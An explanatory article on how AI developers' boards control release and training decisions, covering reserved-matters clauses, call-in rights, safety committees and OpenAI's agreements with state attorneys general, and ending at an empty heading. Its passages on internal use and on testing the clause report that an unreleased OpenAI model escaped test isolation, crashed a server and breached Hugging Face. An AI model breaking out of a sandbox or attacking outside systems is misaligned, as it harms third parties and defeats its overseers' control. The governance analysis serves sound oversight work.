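# How company boards oversee AI safety decisions: reserved matters, committee terms, minutes and directors' duties

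## What a board does and where AI release decisions are made

A board of directors holds the legal power to manage a company or to direct the people who manage it. In a company that builds advanced AI models, that power covers some decisions with consequences far outside the company, such as whether to release, or continue training, a model that can find security flaws in other people's software. In practice, managers make most of these decisions. How much control the board keeps depends largely on internal documents that outsiders rarely see.

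Most of the evidence on how this works comes from the American developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Before that, like most AI developers, it was privately owned.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

A company has three layers: shareholders, directors and managers. Shareholders own the company and vote on a short list of matters, chiefly who sits on the board. Directors act together, normally by majority vote, and can do very little individually. Managers, led by a chief executive, run the business with authority delegated by the board. Under the corporation statute of Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies, the board manages the company's business or directs its management. British companies usually give their boards the same role through their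 articles of association, the company's own rulebook.

Owning a company does not always mean controlling it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the ordinary Anthropic shares on sale to the public carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, while a single special share gives the seven co-founders the other 50.1%. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors.

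The Trust doesn't run the company either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that it can't, because the prospectus lets the trustees elect and remove directors but describes no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap as much in 2023. Trustees who wanted a different chief executive would have to elect directors who would vote for one.

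A board can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a release. It still suggests that the power to fire a chief executive is a poor substitute for the power to reject one of their decisions.

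A board needs some control over AI release decisions, but directors meet only a handful of times a year and most have other jobs, so they could not approve every model update. The board therefore gives the chief executive authority over everything it has not expressly reserved for itself, and the chief executive delegates parts of that authority to the heads of research, product and security.

Whoever decides on a launch usually sees the test results first, hears the objections and sets the date. If the board has reserved no part of that decision for itself, nobody has to tell it anything beforehand, and directors may learn about the launch from the next set of board papers or from the news. They still have the legal power to order the model withdrawn, but by then customers are building on it and a rival may have released a competing one. Withdrawing it will probably cost much more than a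 month's delay would have.

A board can guard against this by making a decision a reserved matter, meaning that managers may not take it without the board's prior approval. Alternatively, it can keep a call-in right, a power to take over or reverse a decision that managers would otherwise make alone. A call-in right is less burdensome and suits a fast-moving company better, but it works only if somebody tells the directors about the decision in time.

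### Listed and unlisted companies

Stock exchanges set rules for how the boards of listed companies organise themselves. Unlisted companies do not have to follow these rules, so they can appoint independent directors or the founders' friends to a committee, or have no committees.

Exchange rules also have gaps. Nasdaq typically requires an independent committee to handle nominations and corporate governance. As The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained in October 2026, the Trust's control of Anthropic's board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from that requirement. Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat on the committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei.

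Disclosure is the larger difference. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker in a discussion of OpenAI that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires companies to publish so little. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus. *The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) predicted that these prospectuses would expose the economics of AI development in a way that no private funding round had required.

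Anthropic's filing revealed a lot about share classes and voting, but it seems to have revealed very little about the board's role in release decisions. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer to its board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

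Large unlisted companies sometimes copy the habits of listed ones. In December 2025, NDTV Profit's *Claude-Maker Anthropic Hires Lawyers For Potential IPO, Races Rival OpenAI To Market* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying it was "fairly standard practice" for companies of Anthropic's scale to operate as if they were publicly traded. But a company can usually drop a rule it adopted voluntarily, and outsiders may never hear that it has.

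An unlisted company usually has few shareholders: founders, employees and some investment funds. They cannot easily sell their shares, so the larger funds bargain for protection when they invest. They often get to choose a director. They may also get investor consent rights, which require the company to get the approval of named shareholders before it does certain things, such as issuing new shares or selling itself. These rights normally protect the investors' money and are not safety controls. The investor's director has the same vote as any other director and owes duties to the company, but may also work for a fund whose returns depend on the next launch.

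Listing on a stock exchange may make it easier or harder for a board to block a release. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform says that companies once had to accept transparency and accountability to a dispersed body of shareholders in exchange for access to public markets, and that policymakers have since weakened those checks. Legal experts in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) worry that a listed company may hesitate to delay a risky model if the delay would hurt its share price. Boards of unlisted companies have no daily share price to consider, but they still face pressure from the next funding round, and some directors are among the people with the most at stake in it.

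### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI's commercial business has been one since October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic as pairing its PBC with a controlling mission entity, which is the Trust. OpenAI's equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

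The public benefit corporation (PBC) form allows directors to put safety ahead of revenue. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even where that hurts shareholder value in the near term. But the form does not require any particular decision to go to the board. A PBC board that has delegated release decisions to its chief executive may learn of releases as late as an ordinary board would.

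### From capability test to launch

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules linking a model's measured dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, security for model weights in eleven and deployment safeguards in twelve. The details vary, but a release tends to follow the same broad steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful guide to these steps because it describes them more fully than most such frameworks.

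OpenAI's staff first run automated evaluations with thresholds set in advance. A score above the threshold indicates that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. If the results are unclear, the company can commission slower work from human experts or outside evaluators. The findings go into a capabilities report.

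Somebody then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, which the scores alone cannot determine. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. People can honestly disagree about that judgment, and wishful thinking can influence it if the launch date is close.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with a protection, gives evidence of how well the protections work and estimates the remaining risk. Protections include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and restricting its riskiest abilities to customers the company has vetted.

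Both reports go to an internal safety group of senior staff. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes. At OpenAI, at least, the group only advises, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision.

The board is the last to be involved in a release decision, if it is involved at all. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees this process. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the criteria for launching its o1 model and the results of the safety evaluations. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press in 2025 (*Who is Zico Kolter?*) that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

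A director considers an AI release last, and so depends on the people who have already chosen the tests, interpreted the scores, judged the safeguards and quite possibly announced a release date.

### The decisions around a release

A board that oversees releases closely could still miss much of what matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and only external deployment is a release in the ordinary sense.

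In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, adds that the company had stopped training its most advanced models the week before and had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A board with authority only over releases would have had a say in the decision to hold back Astra, but not in the decisions about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same week, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier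 reinforcement learning run. If that becomes normal practice, boards will at least be able to ask for that documentation.

Internal use is even easier to overlook because it needs no launch date or announcement. It is not obviously safer than release. In 2026, a model that OpenAI had not released breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, finding that the remaining risk is acceptable can clear a model for continued development and internal use as well as for deployment, so the decision to accept a risk may come well before anyone discusses customers.

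Publishing a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system, deserves separate treatment because, as Just Security points out, the model then exists permanently "beyond anyone's power to withdraw". A call-in right is worthless after publication, so the decision needs prior approval.

Companies can also relax their own safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but someone has to judge whether the company has met them, and the people best placed to do that are likely to be under competitive pressure themselves.

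Finally, whoever can change the safety framework can change the answer to every question above. The 2025 text defined a "Critical" level of cyber capability and required the company to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same post described stronger safeguards for Astra's release. None of this is necessarily improper, and the 2025 text had said to expect an update before any model reached that level. But the power to specify the safeguards was in effect the power to end the halt, so a board that reviews individual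 launches while managers rewrite the framework is overseeing the wrong decisions.

### A fictional developer

The following sections use an invented company, Larkmoor, as an example. Larkmoor is an unlisted AI developer with seven directors: the chief executive, one other founder, two investor appointees and three independents with no other tie to the company. Each director has one vote, so the three independents need the support of a fourth director to pass anything. The two founders and two investor appointees can pass a decision without the independents only if all four agree.

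Larkmoor has announced the launch date of its new model. Three weeks before that date, tests show that the model has crossed a cyber-capability threshold in the company's safety framework. The chief executive wants to keep to the date. Some directors may disagree once they hear about the results. Which documents and duties would let the board say no, and would they work?

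## Reserved matters: which safety decisions must go to the board

Larkmoor's independent directors would be in a much stronger position if a written rule stopped the chief executive from launching the model without a board vote. Companies usually list such rules in a schedule of reserved matters. Most schedules cover takeovers, borrowing and large contracts, which are easy to identify because they require a signed agreement. An AI release is harder to define because it may begin with a handful of test users, or with the company's own staff, weeks before any announcement.

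### Where the list gets its force

Statutes require board approval for a few decisions, such as the annual accounts in Britain or a merger agreement in Delaware. They don't require it for product releases, so a company that wants its board to approve AI releases has to add that rule itself.

In Britain, the model articles are the default rulebook for a private company that does not write its own. Article 3 makes the directors responsible for managing the business and lets them use all the company's powers. Article 4 lets shareholders give the directors orders by special resolution, which takes 75% of the votes, but the resolution cannot undo what the directors have already done. Article 5 lets the directors delegate any of their powers to any person or committee, on any terms they choose, and take those powers back. Article 6 requires committees to follow the board's procedures where they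 apply, unless the directors write different ones.

A reserved list depends on article 5. The chief executive has only the powers that the directors delegate, and the list limits what they delegate. The directors can adopt or scrap the list by an ordinary board resolution, without asking the shareholders.

The Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries in the UK and Ireland, publishes a template schedule of matters reserved for the board, which many companies adapt. Its headings include strategy, capital, financial reporting, internal controls, major contracts, board appointments and pay. The institute also advises boards to agree in advance how they will make urgent decisions between meetings. The template is for ordinary companies, so an AI developer that copied it unchanged would probably need board approval for major contracts such as an office lease,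 but not for releasing a model that can hack into banks.

Delaware law has much the same effect, though its rules are different. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts the business under the board's direction, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Under section 142, officers get their duties from the bylaws or board resolutions, so a resolution can limit what the chief executive may do.

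A Delaware company can put its list of reserved matters in the charter, the bylaws or a board resolution, and the choice determines how hard the list is to remove. A charter amendment normally needs a shareholder vote as well as a board resolution. Shareholders can change the bylaws, and so can directors if the charter allows it. A majority of directors can repeal a resolution at any meeting.

If Larkmoor's list is only a board resolution, the two founders and two investor appointees could repeal it on the morning of the launch. The same four could also vote to approve the launch, so protecting the list from repeal matters most when it requires more than a simple majority, such as the support of at least two independent directors. That requirement belongs in the charter or the articles, because a board cannot normally change its own voting rules by resolution.

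The choice also affects what outsiders can see. Anyone can get a copy of a Delaware company's charter or a British company's articles, but an unlisted company's board resolutions stay private.

### Who has to act first

If the board does not respond, managers cannot proceed with a reserved matter, but a decision subject to call-in stands.

The difference can decide a close vote. Suppose that Larkmoor's founders and one investor appointee want to launch, the three independents want to wait, and the other investor appointee is on a plane. The vote is three against three. If the launch is a reserved matter, the motion to approve it fails and the model stays where it is. If the board has only a call-in right, the motion to stop the launch fails and customers get the model. (The British model articles give the chair a casting vote, which would break the tie. A company that wants a deadlock to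 mean "no" should remove it for these decisions.)

OpenAI's board has had a call-in right, which lets it reverse a release decision by the company's leadership, since at least December 2023, when OpenAI disclosed it, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI enables board to ‘override’ the CEO’s model release decisions* (2023). OpenAI kept the right in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee is to have "visibility into processes", but there is no minimum notice before a launch, so directors may hear too late to use the right.

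When a shareholder has a consent right, failure to reply usually counts as refusal, though some contracts treat it as consent after a set period. Unlike a director, who must decide in the company's interest, a shareholder can generally refuse consent for selfish reasons. Whether a consent right over AI releases improved safety would therefore depend on the shareholder who held it.

Delaware law on how far consent rights can go has changed. Before the investment bank Moelis & Company listed in 2014, it signed an agreement that required written approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held these rights invalid because together they took away too much of the authority that section 141(a) gives the board. The judge reasoned that the company could have put similar rights in its charter, but not in a private contract.

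The state legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), in force since August 2024. It allows a corporation to promise current or future shareholders by contract that it will not take specified actions without their consent. In 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late. It did not decide whether the original agreement had restricted the board too much.

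Section 122(18) could be useful or dangerous for an AI developer. A nonprofit shareholder could bargain for the right to approve releases, but a venture fund could bargain for the right to approve any delay of more than a month, and the board could then not hold back a model for longer than that without the fund's consent. The safest course is not to sign such a contract with the fund, although directors would still owe their duties when signing it and a court might refuse to enforce the worst versions.

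### Taking a clause apart

If a schedule reserves "the release of advanced models" to the board without defining the terms, managers are left to decide what counts as advanced and what counts as a release. A workable clause has to cover several more points.

The first step is to define the trigger, meaning which deployments must go to the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers a fairly good starting point, although OpenAI uses it to decide which deployments need internal review. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, powerful agents that only its own staff will use, and changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further). Smaller updates count if they bring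 "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A company can only discover an unexpected increase by testing for it, so this kind of trigger only works if someone tests the smaller updates too.

Somebody then has to decide whether a particular model meets the trigger. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, and its chair makes the final decision when one is needed. The company's leadership appoints the chair and members for one-year terms and can also make decisions without the group. This may be reasonable for an advisory body, but it would be a poor way to decide what reaches the board, because the chief executive would be choosing the people who determine when the chief executive needs permission. A better rule would let any director bring a case to the board, with no one able to block it.

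The clause should also specify what evidence directors must receive before they vote, and how far in advance. Otherwise managers can comply by sending them 200 pages a few hours before the vote.

Every schedule of reserved matters needs an exception for emergencies, because a board cannot meet within the hour. But an exception for "urgent commercial need" would cover most AI launches, since a rival's release can feel like an emergency to the people who run a company. The exception should therefore allow managers to reduce risk without a vote, by restricting or withdrawing a model, but never to release one. If a model already in use has a serious flaw, though, the quickest repair may be to replace it with a newer version, which is itself a release. The exception could allow this if the new version is no more capable than the old one.

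Finally, managers may split a large release into small ones without any bad intent. A company gives a model to 50 customers, then 500, then everyone, and each step looks like a modest extension of the last. Capability can also grow this way, through five updates that each add too little to seem worth the board's time. The remedy is to measure each step against the last version the board approved rather than the last version the company released.

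Larkmoor's board might adopt something like this:

A reserved-matters clause can require managers to obtain the board's approval before they give anyone outside the company access to a covered model, let staff or software agents use one with access to the internet or to live company systems, publish its weights, change the safety framework, or weaken a safeguard on which an earlier approval relied. Under this clause, every new or updated model is covered unless the head of safety certifies in writing that tests have ruled out its reaching a capability threshold, and any director may set that certificate aside by written notice. Every director must have the capability and safeguards reports, and any written dissent from staff, at least five working days before the vote, and managers may not proceed without a recorded vote in favour. An approval extends only to the version, users and safeguards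 in the papers, and managers must measure later changes against the last version that the board approved. In an emergency, the chief executive may restrict or withdraw a model at once, and must tell the board within 24 hours.

Item 1(d) exists because safeguards cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Managers who are short of computing capacity will be tempted to reduce such monitoring after the launch, when the board is no longer checking.

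### Testing the clause

Larkmoor's chief executive has three weeks until the release date, and the model is over the cyber threshold. Suppose he proposes to keep that date but give the model to only 40 trusted customers and call it a research preview. Item 1(a) still requires a vote, because those customers are outside the company.

Read literally, Larkmoor's clause also covers the outside experts the company wants to hire to test the model for safety. OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have access to some unreleased models. Larkmoor's clause would delay such work until the board had voted, so it needs an exception for evaluators under contract, narrow enough that a customer doesn't qualify just by giving feedback.

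Next the chief executive proposes to let Larkmoor's own engineers use the model until the board meets. Item 1(b) requires a vote if the model can reach the internet or live systems. But the Hugging Face breach shows how this clause could fail. OpenAI's agents were in tests that were supposed to isolate them, so on paper they had no internet access.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The coalition says the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and that OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about any of this beforehand is not public.

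Larkmoor's clause would not have sent any of those decisions to its board, because none of them involved releasing a model or giving staff access to one. Larkmoor should add, as item 1(e), the decision to resume a test or training run after a model has broken out of its isolation. Such decisions are rare enough for a board to handle, and they arise when work has already paused for repairs.

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A board could also reserve either step. OpenAI has been working on a framework to codify its proposed safety documentation for training runs, which would give a board specific documents to ask for before a run continues.

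The last case to test is a model just below the threshold. Suppose Larkmoor's framework sets the threshold at solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 47%. A clause covering only models that "have reached" the threshold would leave decisions about this one to the managers. But a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and better tools next month might add five points. Astra was in a similar position when OpenAI first assessed that it might reach the Critical level. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and concluded that it had. A board with authority only over models already at that level would have had no say between the two assessments.

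Under Larkmoor's item 2, the head of safety cannot honestly certify that the tests have ruled out the threshold, so the decision goes to the board. The drawback of this wording is that tests will rule out less and less as models improve, and nearly every update may need a vote. Directors who have to vote on every update will soon stop reading the board papers. The company would do better to give the routine cases to a committee than to loosen the definition.

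Item 2 also relies heavily on one employee. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, the launch schedule may come to influence the certificate. The board can reduce that risk by reserving decisions on that person's appointment, pay and dismissal to itself, as many banks do with their chief risk officers.

### If the chief executive launches anyway

If Larkmoor's chief executive ignores the clause and opens the model to customers on the announced date, the launch is almost certainly not legally void.

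Section 40 of the UK Companies Act 2006 protects people who deal with a company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limits in the company's constitution. Outsiders need not check for such limits, and the law presumes their good faith. Knowing that an act exceeded the directors' powers is not enough, on its own, to show bad faith.

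Section 40 may not be the most important rule here, because a schedule adopted by the board limits the managers rather than the directors. The courts apply the ordinary law of agency to managers. A company that appoints a chief executive represents to the world that he has the usual powers of that office, including the power to sign up customers. Delaware courts reason in much the same way. The contracts therefore bind Larkmoor, whatever its internal schedule provides.

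Inside the company, the chief executive has exceeded his authority, and the board can discipline or dismiss him. Because he is also a director, he has a personal duty under section 171 in British law to act in accordance with the company's constitution, which here includes decisions the board has properly taken. The company could sue him for its losses. But his savings will cover little of the cost of a major cyberattack, and the board may be reluctant to sue him if the launch has made money.

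Unless the chief executive has published the weights, the board can still order the model withdrawn, and well-drafted customer terms will let the company suspend the service.

A reserved matter therefore works best when it prevents a launch the board has not approved. Larkmoor could write into its larger contracts that access begins only after board approval. Customers who know about this condition can hardly claim that they relied on the chief executive's usual powers. Larkmoor could also set up its systems so that engineers cannot open a covered model to outsiders until the company secretary has recorded the board's approval. This is ordinary access control, and it would probably do more to prevent an unapproved launch than strong wording in the schedule of reserved matters.

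### What the developers have promised

None of the six large developers' safety frameworks in the table below makes a model's release a reserved matter.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that the promised rewrite had not yet appeared. OpenAI's November 2026 post describes newer internal steps but does not set out a new rule for the board. The other entries come from the 2025 texts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its row shows what it promised in 2025.

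| Developer (year of text) | Who decides on release | Board approval required? | Is the board informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group | No, but the board may reverse the decision | A board committee has "visibility" and can demand reports |
| Anthropic (2025) | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not for a release, but yes for changes to the policy | Yes, before the company goes ahead; so is the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
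| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal governance councils | No | No rule for individual releases |
| Microsoft (2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | No | General board oversight only |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | No | No rule for individual releases |
| xAI (2025) | No final decision-maker named; "risk owners" handle particular risks | No | No rule for individual releases |

A company may have an unpublished schedule of reserved matters that is stricter than its public framework. AI models are also just one of many kinds of product at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and their boards could not sensibly vote on each product. This excuse is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is building these models.

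Anthropic's 2025 rule was better than a call-in right alone in one respect, because it required the chief executive to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board before going ahead. This gave directors a chance to object, but the rule set no minimum time for them to do so.

The developers also differ over who may change the rules. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the board to approve any changes, after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision, as with any other decision under the framework. The board can presumably reverse a change to the framework, as it can reverse a release, but nobody has to ask it first. The lack of a requirement to ask the board before changing the framework seems to be the larger weakness, because so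 much depends on where the thresholds are set.

OpenAI's framework also has a simpler drafting problem. It gives "the Board" the power to reverse decisions, but since October 2025 OpenAI has had two boards, one for the nonprofit and one for the business. Not For Private Gain points out that the text has not been updated to reflect the restructuring. Most directors sit on both boards, so the ambiguity may never cause trouble. But if the two boards disagreed about a launch, their lawyers would dispute which one held the power to reverse it.

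OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version and objects, among other things, that it does not make the advisory group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. The coalition adds that OpenAI faces penalties under California's AI safety law if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework. If the coalition is right, the newer framework contains less about who decides than the Preparedness Framework, which has no such penalties behind it.

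### The approval list in OpenAI's agreement with California

One real list of decisions that need prior approval is public. Before California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, the company signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraph 7 lists six acts for which OpenAI's business needs the nonprofit's prior written approval:

1. amending the business's Corporate Governance Guidelines;
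2. amending the part of its charter that states its mission;
3. agreeing to or completing a sale of the company, or of material assets;
4. issuing more Class N shares, the special class through which the nonprofit controls the business;
5. creating other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some ordinary shares;
6. changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

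Strictly speaking, these are investor consent rights, because a shareholder gives the approval, not the business's own board. They resemble the protections a careful venture fund would ask for, except that the shareholder is a charity. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to the most important changes, such as a change of control or mission. Delaware's attorney general negotiated parallel conditions and will receive advance notice of significant corporate governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI had taken any of the six steps without approval.

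None of the six items is about a model. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI's business would need written approval to create a new class of voting shares, but not to release a system at the Critical level or to resume a training run after a breach. The first item might cover such decisions indirectly, because if the guidelines listed reserved safety decisions, the business could not amend that list without the nonprofit's approval.

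Paragraph 7 is easy to apply because each act involves a legal document, and a lawyer can tell whether the company has signed it. A breach is also easier to repair. Delaware courts can treat shares issued in violation of a charter as void, but no court can take back information that customers have already seen from a model.

Other paragraphs of the memorandum promise the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right should mean that managers ask before they act, which would be stronger than the power to reverse decisions in the Preparedness Framework. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave that reading some support when he testified in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had sometimes delayed a model by asking for more data "prior to final review",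 which suggests that a review normally comes before the launch.

The wording is much looser than paragraph 7's, though. The memorandum defines the approval right partly by reference to "current practice" before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that a document from September 2024 apparently sets out that practice. Neither that document nor the contract that creates the right is public, so outsiders cannot tell who decides that an action relates to safety, or whether a launch may go ahead while the committee is waiting for an answer.

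## Terms of reference for a board safety committee

Under Larkmoor's clause, almost every model update could go to the board. Its seven directors have other jobs and will not read that many safety reports carefully, but a committee of three might. A board can delegate some of its decisions to such a committee, which meets more often and gets to know one subject well. The committee's terms of reference (in the United States, its charter) set out its membership, powers, access to information and reporting duties.

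Outsiders can learn little about a safety committee's powers from its name, because one committee may be able to stop a launch while another can only ask about it afterwards.

### How a board passes power to a committee

Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a board create a committee of one or more directors and give it almost any of the board's powers, by resolution or in the bylaws. The main exceptions are that a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve steps that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as a merger. Releasing a model is neither, so a Delaware board can delegate that decision completely to a committee.

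Only directors can sit on a Delaware committee that exercises the board's powers. Under article 5 of the British model articles, a board could give an outside scientist a seat and a vote on such a committee.

A committee may also be able to delegate its powers further than the board intended. A Delaware committee can pass its powers to a subcommittee, which can be a single director, unless the board forbids it. Under the British model articles, a committee can delegate further only if the directors have said so.

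If a committee has the power to decide, managers cannot go ahead with a launch it refuses. If it can only recommend, its advice goes to the full board, which can reject it or never discuss it. Larkmoor's board has three independent directors and four others. If the three independents make up a committee with the power to decide, two of them can stop a launch that the other four directors want. If the committee can only recommend, those four can outvote the independents on the full board.

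The verbs in a committee's terms usually show which power it has. A committee that may "approve", "require" or "halt" can control what managers do next, but one that may only "review", "monitor" or "oversee" cannot refuse anything.

The board can normally take back the committee's power by majority vote, or change the committee's members. At Larkmoor, the four directors could therefore abolish the committee as soon as it said no. Larkmoor can prevent this by requiring the support of at least two independent directors for any change to the committee, as it does for its list of reserved matters.

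Directors who are not on the committee keep some responsibility for its work. Delaware law lets them rely on a committee's reports in good faith. In *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), which followed the collapse of Barings Bank, the English High Court held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board, but it later gained the power to stop a release. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, as the company started training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards.

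The chief executive and people who worked for him made up six of those nine members. This was a reasonable way to gather expertise, but it made the group poorly suited to checking the chief executive's decisions. The group also could not have exercised the board's powers under section 141(c), because five of its members were not directors.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

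The board then adopted the committee's recommendations, including making the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out the changes on 16 September. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Taylor and the employees left the committee, as did Altman, whose departure Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use.

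The committee also gained authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could delay one by itself. In an update on its voluntary commitments the following February, OpenAI (2025) described the authority as the committee's and did not mention the full board.

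OpenAI also said in September 2024 that the committee would approve a new framework containing success criteria for launches. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 leaves changes to the chief executive or his delegate, so it is unclear how much say the committee has over the standards it applies.

As part of its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI set out the committee's powers in a memorandum agreed with the California Attorney General. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it. This matters because managers cannot settle the question by showing that the model passed its tests. Kolter has since testified that the committee has used its authority to seek delays. Under paragraph 8, members deciding safety and security issues may consider only OpenAI's mission,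 not shareholders' financial interests.

Paragraph 9 made the committee part of the nonprofit. This separates it from the people who run the business but creates a legal difficulty, because a committee takes its powers from the board that created it, and the business now has a different board. The memorandum therefore requires the nonprofit and the business to sign a contract giving the committee its approval right.

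The right lasts only as long as that contract provides for it. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy of the contract and any material amendments, and the nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. This notice gives the attorney general time to object, but not a veto. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

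The terms announced by the Delaware Department of Justice required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the business's board within a year. The committee's membership changed again in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano and put him on the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

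### What OpenAI has not published

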